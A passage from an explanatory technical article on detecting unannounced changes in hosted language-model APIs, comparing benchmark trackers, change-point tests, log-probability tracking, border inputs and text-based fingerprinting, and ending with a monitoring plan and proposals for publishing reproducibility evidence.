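The tracker makes the same assumption as the pooled binomial formula. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the changes in pass rate that the tracker requires for significance at the 5% level. The table compares these thresholds with two calculations for a pass rate of 50%. The last column assumes that the tracker uses the same problems every day and that their within-item variance is 0.064, as in the running example.

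| Answers | Tracker's threshold | Binomial formula | Noise on fixed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (one day) | 13.8 points | 13.9 points | 7.0 points |
| 350 (one week) | 4.8 points | 5.2 points | 2.6 points |
| 1,400 (four weeks) | 2.3 points | 2.6 points | 1.3 points |

If the problems are the same every day, the daily threshold is about twice as high as it needs to be. Single-day false alarms would be extremely rare, but a ten-point fall would usually go unreported. The tracker's developer acknowledged in an online discussion that the daily intervals were too wide to be very useful and that weekly figures were more sensitive.

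In January 2026 the tracker reported a significant fall, from a baseline of 58% to 54%. Under the binomial formula, a four-point fall from an exactly known baseline needs about 590 answers, or 12 days of results, to be significant. The reported fall must therefore have come from several weeks of data rather than one day. If the baseline was estimated from an equal number of answers, each period would need about 1,170. The source of the baseline matters even more on fixed items, where a baseline from three daily runs would have a standard error of about 2 points, which could account for half of the reported fall.

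The alarm attracted wide attention when qwesr123 posted *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* on the discussion site Hacker News. A member of Anthropic's Claude Code team replied that the company had introduced a fault in Claude Code's harness on 26 January and withdrawn it on 28 January. This confirmed that there was a fault in the right period, but not that it caused the alarm. A three-day fault would have had to lower the pass rate by 40 points on each day if the 54% was a 30-day average, and still by 16 points if it was a 12-day average. A drop that large should have been obvious in the daily scores, so most of the fall probably had another cause, such as an inaccurate baseline or a longer-lasting change.

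One of SWE-bench's creators suggested in the discussion that the tracker should run 300 problems five or ten times a day, because overloaded servers and other random influences can move the score. Five runs would reduce the standard deviation from 3.6 points to about 0.7. The developer estimated that 50 problems a day would cost $100 to $150 through the API, so the 1,500 answers from five runs would cost $3,000 to $4,500.

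Another participant objected that a tracker should detect the effects of overloaded servers instead of averaging them away. That would suit a customer, who wants to know about any loss of quality, whatever the cause. A researcher who wants to know whether the weights changed has to treat load as noise, and would need to record response times to separate its effects from those of a weight change.

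### AI Stupid Level and DailyBench

The tracker AI Stupid Level uses Page-Hinkley detectors, a relative of the CUSUM test for data that arrive one value at a time. To look for a fall, a detector compares each new score $y_i$ with the average so far, $\bar{y}_i$, subtracts a small allowance $\delta$, and adds up the results:

$$U_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(\bar{y}_i - y_i - \delta\right).$$

It raises an alarm when $U_t$ rises more than a threshold $\lambda$ above its lowest value so far. The allowance cancels small random falls, so they don't accumulate, while a lasting fall adds to the total with every run.

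Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the allowance is half a standard deviation (0.55 points) and the threshold is five standard deviations (5.5 points). A lasting fall of 2.2 points would initially add 1.65 points per run to the cumulative sum, so the alarm would come after about four runs. A lasting fall of 0.5 points would be smaller than the allowance and would usually go undetected for a long time.

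The formula doesn't require a particular distribution, but the false-alarm rate depends on how $\delta$ and $\lambda$ compare with the noise. A threshold of five standard deviations, set for the idle server in the earlier example with its noise of 0.4 points, would be 2 points. Under load, the same threshold would be only two standard deviations, and false alarms would soon occur.

DailyBench was an earlier attempt at the same kind of monitoring. According to Chauvin and colleagues, it ran a version of HELM Lite, a collection of general benchmarks, on five models four times a day. They mention no test for change and no confirmed cause of any change. Unlike a once-daily tracker, four runs a day allow comparisons between hours as well as between days.

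The project ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, or about $200 in total. By then it had collected up to 160 runs per model. 160 runs would be just enough for a lag-1 test to detect the running example's 1.1-point step with 80% power.

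## Which methods detect silent changes better?

The public trackers test a series of total scores. A total score stays the same if an update makes a model fail ten items it used to pass and pass ten others it used to fail. Total scores also miss changes in wording that don't affect the marks. More sensitive methods store a baseline of answers or token probabilities from a known date and test whether new outputs come from the same distribution.

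### Comparing item by item

The simplest of these methods needs only marked benchmark answers. Chauvin and colleagues used a version of it as a yardstick for their own method. The evaluator:

1. runs every item several times in a baseline period and again in a later one;
2. calculates each item's pass rate in both periods;
3. averages the absolute differences between the two pass rates over all items;
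4. gets a p-value from a permutation test that shuffles each item's answers between the two periods.

Taking the absolute value of each item's difference between periods stops gains and losses from cancelling. Suppose that about a quarter of the running example's 500 items each have a 50% chance of passing and that the model always passes or always fails the rest, which gives the within-item variance of 0.064. With ten runs in each period, the 20 changed items would put the average absolute difference more than nine standard deviations above its mean across shuffles. Each period needs at least two runs, because with only one, shuffling can only swap an item's two answers, which doesn't change the absolute difference.

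The total is still the better statistic when a change pushes many items slightly in the same direction. If each item that passes about half the time became about four percentage points less likely to pass, the total score would fall by 1.1 points. With ten runs per period, this drop would shift the difference between total scores by 2.2 standard deviations, but the average absolute difference by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. An evaluator can calculate both statistics from the same answers.

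### Comparing the text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the answers themselves instead of their scores. The test needs two sets of answers to the same prompts. To check one API for drift, the evaluator can use earlier answers from that API as the reference.

The test measures the similarity of two answers, $k(y, y')$, by counting the positions at which they have the same token, or the same character if the API returns only text. It then calculates a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

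$$\text{MMD} = E\,k(\text{old}, \text{old}') + E\,k(\text{new}, \text{new}') - 2\,E\,k(\text{old}, \text{new}),$$

where $E$ is the average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. If nothing has changed, an old answer resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the discrepancy is zero apart from sampling noise. Shuffling answers between the two sets gives the p-value.

Suppose a model starts its answers with "The" 90% of the time and "A" 10% of the time, and an update changes these shares to 60% and 40%. Two old answers start with the same word with probability 0.82, two new ones with probability 0.52, and one of each with probability 0.58. The discrepancy, based on the first word alone, is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. A grader that checks only the final answer might record no change.

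In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models with watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in the text) or reduced numerical precision. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave outputs that differed from those of the published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

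MMD is a squared distance, so it shrinks quickly when a fault affects only some requests. If 16% of requests went to another model, as at the peak of Anthropic's routing error, MMD would be only 2.6% (0.16²) of its value for a complete switch.

### Log-probability tracking

Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. The method of Chauvin and colleagues uses these numbers directly:

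1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, with the log probabilities of the leading candidates (most providers that return them give 20).
2. Repeat this, say, ten times in each period, because numerical noise makes the values fluctuate.
3. Average each token's log probability in each period. If a token is missing from a response, use the lowest value in that response.
4. Average the absolute differences over all $K$ tokens:

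$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|\bar{a}_i^{\text{old}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{new}}\right|.$$

5. Shuffle the responses between the periods to get a p-value.

A prompt of one meaningless letter is enough to detect a change because most modifications, such as further training, affect all of a model's weights and therefore its response to almost any prompt. Longer prompts improved detection by only about one percentage point.

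Detecting a change takes far fewer responses if the evaluator can read a token's probability instead of estimating it from answers. Suppose an update raises the probability of one token from 30% to 31%. An evaluator who only counted how often that token appeared would need about 26,000 answers in each period for an 80% chance of detecting the change with a one-sided 5% test. An evaluator who read the token's log probability would see it rise by 0.033. If numerical noise gave that reading a standard deviation of 0.02, about five responses in each period would be enough.

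### Border inputs

Most APIs don't return log probabilities, so in their later study, Chauvin and colleagues looked for prompts that make small changes visible in the text. On these prompts, which they call border inputs, the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied, so a tiny change to the model can change which one it outputs.

If the logits of the two leading tokens differ by $g$ and all others are negligible, the first token's probability at temperature $T$ is

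$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}.$$

Low temperature helps detect an update only if the top two tokens are tied. Suppose an update increases the logit gap between them from 0 to 0.05. At temperature 1, the first token's probability rises from 50% to 51%, which is very hard to detect. At temperature 0.01, it rises to 99.3%. On an ordinary prompt with a gap of 3, the same update has no visible effect at temperature 0.01, because the model picks the first token practically every time both before and after the update.

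The evaluator finds border inputs by sending very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that give more than one answer. Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding and numerical noise make near-ties behave like ties. The standard version uses five border inputs, with 50 baseline answers to each and three new answers at every check.

With only three answers per prompt, the false alarm rate depends heavily on the alarm rule. If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same token three times in a row with probability 1/4. With five prompts, an alarm that goes off when any prompt gives the same token three times would go off falsely in 76% of checks. An alarm that goes off only when all five prompts do so would go off falsely in one check in 1,024, or eight or nine times a year with hourly checks. Requiring this result in two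 consecutive checks would reduce false alarms to fewer than one a century, if successive checks were independent.

### Accuracy and cost on the same test

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It contains 290 altered models, 58 made from each of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They made each variant by training the original model on between 1 and 512 extra conversations, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them.

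The accuracy measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a method's statistic is higher for a randomly chosen changed model than for an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Per-item test, 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
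| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices and one answer per prompt each hour. A full test needs ten answers per prompt, which take ten hours to collect.

The first two intervals overlap widely, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking over the per-item test is that it costs less. It also detected smaller changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions needed about one in 16 and Model Equality Testing needed half. All three methods struggled to detect LoRA, a form of training that makes much smaller changes to a model. One step of LoRA moved the smallest model's weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary training.

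These results come from the developers of the winning method. TinyChange includes only changes to the weights of fairly small models, and it doesn't cover new system prompts, faulty routing or changes that affect only some requests.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, border inputs reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best text-only alternative, Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, reached 0.61 at the same cost.

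Chauvin and colleagues also searched for border inputs on 131 live endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of endpoints after trying up to 1,000 prompts, and on 78% after raising the limit to 2,000 and including models that can't answer without reasoning first. They left out endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so the result may not hold for the most expensive models. A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for another, so the evaluator may have to search again after every change.

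### Models that hide their probabilities

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities, and newer models often don't. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes an OpenAI error message saying that reasoning models don't support them, although GPT-5.1 still returned some. Border inputs have a similar limitation. They need a very low temperature, but Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the temperature setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

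A text-only alternative is to ask the model to choose from a short list and record how often it gives each answer. When asked for a random number, for instance, models return some numbers more often than others, and those numbers differ between models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use five such prompts. They collect 1,000 answers to each as a baseline and 50 for each later check, apply a chi-square test to every prompt, and combine the five p-values, giving the smallest ones the most influence.

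The test was designed to catch resellers who substitute a cheaper model, and was tried on all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models. For the four models whose costs were examined, it made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. A check of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and a baseline cost at most $0.96. But replacing the whole model is a much larger change than most drift. If an update moved the share of one answer from 50% to 55%, the shift would be only 0.7 standard deviations with 50 new answers, so a single check would probably miss it.

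Repeated checks can accumulate such weak evidence. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) send 800 short requests every few hours, convert the answers into numerical vectors that represent their content, and compare the vectors with a baseline. They combine the p-values from successive checks, and after each alarm the latest answers become the new baseline. In tests on their own server, changes of model, serving software and numerical precision raised an alarm at the next check. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect. Checks reuse the same baseline until an alarm, so an unusual baseline will make them all look slightly abnormal. Collecting more baseline answers reduces this problem.

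### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm doesn't identify its cause. Miao and colleagues can name the substitute that best fits the answers, but only from a list of candidates and by assuming that a substitution took place. They found that changing the settings could trigger their test even when the model was the same. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues got a rare explanation for an alarm when the provider, Parasail, confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed.

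*API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers choose different temperatures, cutoffs and system prompts, usually without documenting them, so a legitimate choice can look like a substitution when an endpoint is compared with one reference deployment. Comparing an endpoint with its own past avoids this problem because differences between providers don't affect the result, and an unannounced change to one of these settings does count as drift.

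A detected change may also be irrelevant to the evaluator's task. On coding problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the text discrepancy and the difference in accuracy ($R^2$ = 0.392). *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) instead tests a score for the behaviour of interest, such as toxicity, and lets the evaluator set a tolerance for changes too small to matter. The test starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it after each batch of answers by a factor that averages at most 1 if behaviour has stayed within the tolerance. It raises an alarm when the value reaches 20. If behaviour stays within the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 1/20, however often the evaluator checks.

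A change that matters may also appear only in a specialised test. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models to make startup investments and varied the founder's gender, origin and university while keeping the pitch the same. One model was still available under the same name a year later, and it favoured founders from elite universities only about four-fifths as much as before. A one-letter probe could have shown that the model had changed, but not that this bias had weakened.

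Providers can defeat probes, deliberately or not. They could recognise the prompts and send them to the original model, or return stored answers. They can also refuse requests for very short outputs, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a method that avoids recognisable query patterns, but it needs a local copy of the genuine model, so it can't be used on closed models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Model Equality Testing to unofficial resellers, warns that a pass covers only the samples tested and doesn't certify the service.

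### A monitoring plan for the 500-item benchmark

The evaluator in the running example can combine a sensitive probe with the benchmark that actually matters. The plan has five parts.

**An hourly probe** detects and dates changes in the outputs. If the API returns log probabilities, one request an hour is enough. If it accepts temperature 0, the evaluator can use border inputs. If it does neither, the evaluator can collect 1,000 answers to each of five choice prompts over the first two days, then send each prompt twice an hour and test the 48 answers per prompt once a day. With 28 daily tests, a threshold of 0.05/28, or about 0.0018, limits the risk of a false alarm over the month to about 5%. This would cost a little over $2 at the highest prices in the study by Miao and colleagues.

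**Benchmark runs spread over the day** measure whether a change affects the task. Every day, the evaluator sends each item twice in quick succession at a random time. The random timing averages over busy and quiet hours, and two answers per item reduce the noise in the daily score from 1.1 to 0.8 points. The pairs also measure the noise floor continuously. About 64 of the 500 pairs should disagree each day, and a lasting rise would mean the answers have become less consistent. The evaluator has to make sure that the second answer isn't a stored copy of the first.

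**A pinned reference model** runs deterministically on the evaluator's own server and receives the same items at the same times as the hosted model. Its scores should never change, so any difference points to the harness or grader.

The evaluator uses **a change-point test** to check whether the score has shifted. If the probe raised an alarm, the evaluator compares the scores before and after that date, which is valid because the date comes from separate data. Otherwise, the evaluator uses a CUSUM test. A single test at the end of the month has a false-alarm rate of 5%. For a step in the middle of the month, the before-and-after comparison has 80% power to detect a shift of about 0.7 points, and CUSUM has the same power for a shift of about 0.8 points. Checking the scores every day requires a test that allows for repeated looks, such as the one by Richter and colleagues.

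**A white-noise test** checks whether the noise is independent from day to day, as those error rates assume. The evaluator subtracts the average score on each side of any detected change, then calculates the lag-1 autocorrelation and compares it with the values obtained by shuffling the days within each side. With thirty days of data, the test has 80% power only if the correlation is strong, at about 0.45 or more. If the test finds autocorrelation, the evaluator should treat the change-point result with caution, because the noise may be correlated or there may be a second change.

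The combination of results narrows down the explanation:

| Probe | Benchmark score | Reference model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | Same | A change at the provider that affects the task |
| Changed | No detectable change | Same | A change too small or too irrelevant to move the score, or gains and losses that cancel |
| Same | Changed | Same | A change that the probe doesn't reach, such as one later in long answers, or a false alarm |
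| Same | Changed | Changed | A fault in the harness or grader |

In the second case, the per-item test can show whether gains on some items cancelled losses on others. If the probe's alarm came mid-month, the evaluator already has about 30 answers per item from before it and about 30 from after.

The plan is weakest against rare faults. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server, as in the early weeks of Anthropic's routing error, a probe that sent one request an hour would reach that server about once every five days. The server's unusual log probabilities might stand out in a plot but would barely change a daily average.

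### Publishing the evidence with the results

Researchers who publish results from a hosted model could supply similar material, so that others can check whether the model has changed since. A 2026 position paper, *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, proposes that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) require it whenever a paper's main claims rely on such a model. Authors would provide:

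- a small set of probes for properties that should stay constant, such as whether the model follows a required output format, calls a tool correctly or refuses a certain request;
- machine-readable records of how they obtained the results;
- a script that repeats the probes at limited cost.

Pass-or-fail probes like these are easy to rerun and interpret, but they can miss smaller changes. A model could follow the required format every time while its accuracy fell by several points. Including the graded answers to every item would also let later researchers run the per-item test.

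The position paper also recommends that providers supply behavioural version numbers and machine-readable changelogs. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) also compares hosted models with ordinary software, where developers can test a new version of a component before they adopt it. Facchini goes further and recommends that every API response identify the version that produced it. Such a record would reveal changes too small or too rare for a probe to catch, if it covered the serving software and settings as well as the weights. The system fingerprints that some providers already attach to responses fall short of such a record, since they didn't predict whether two answers would agree in Zhu and Zhang's tests.
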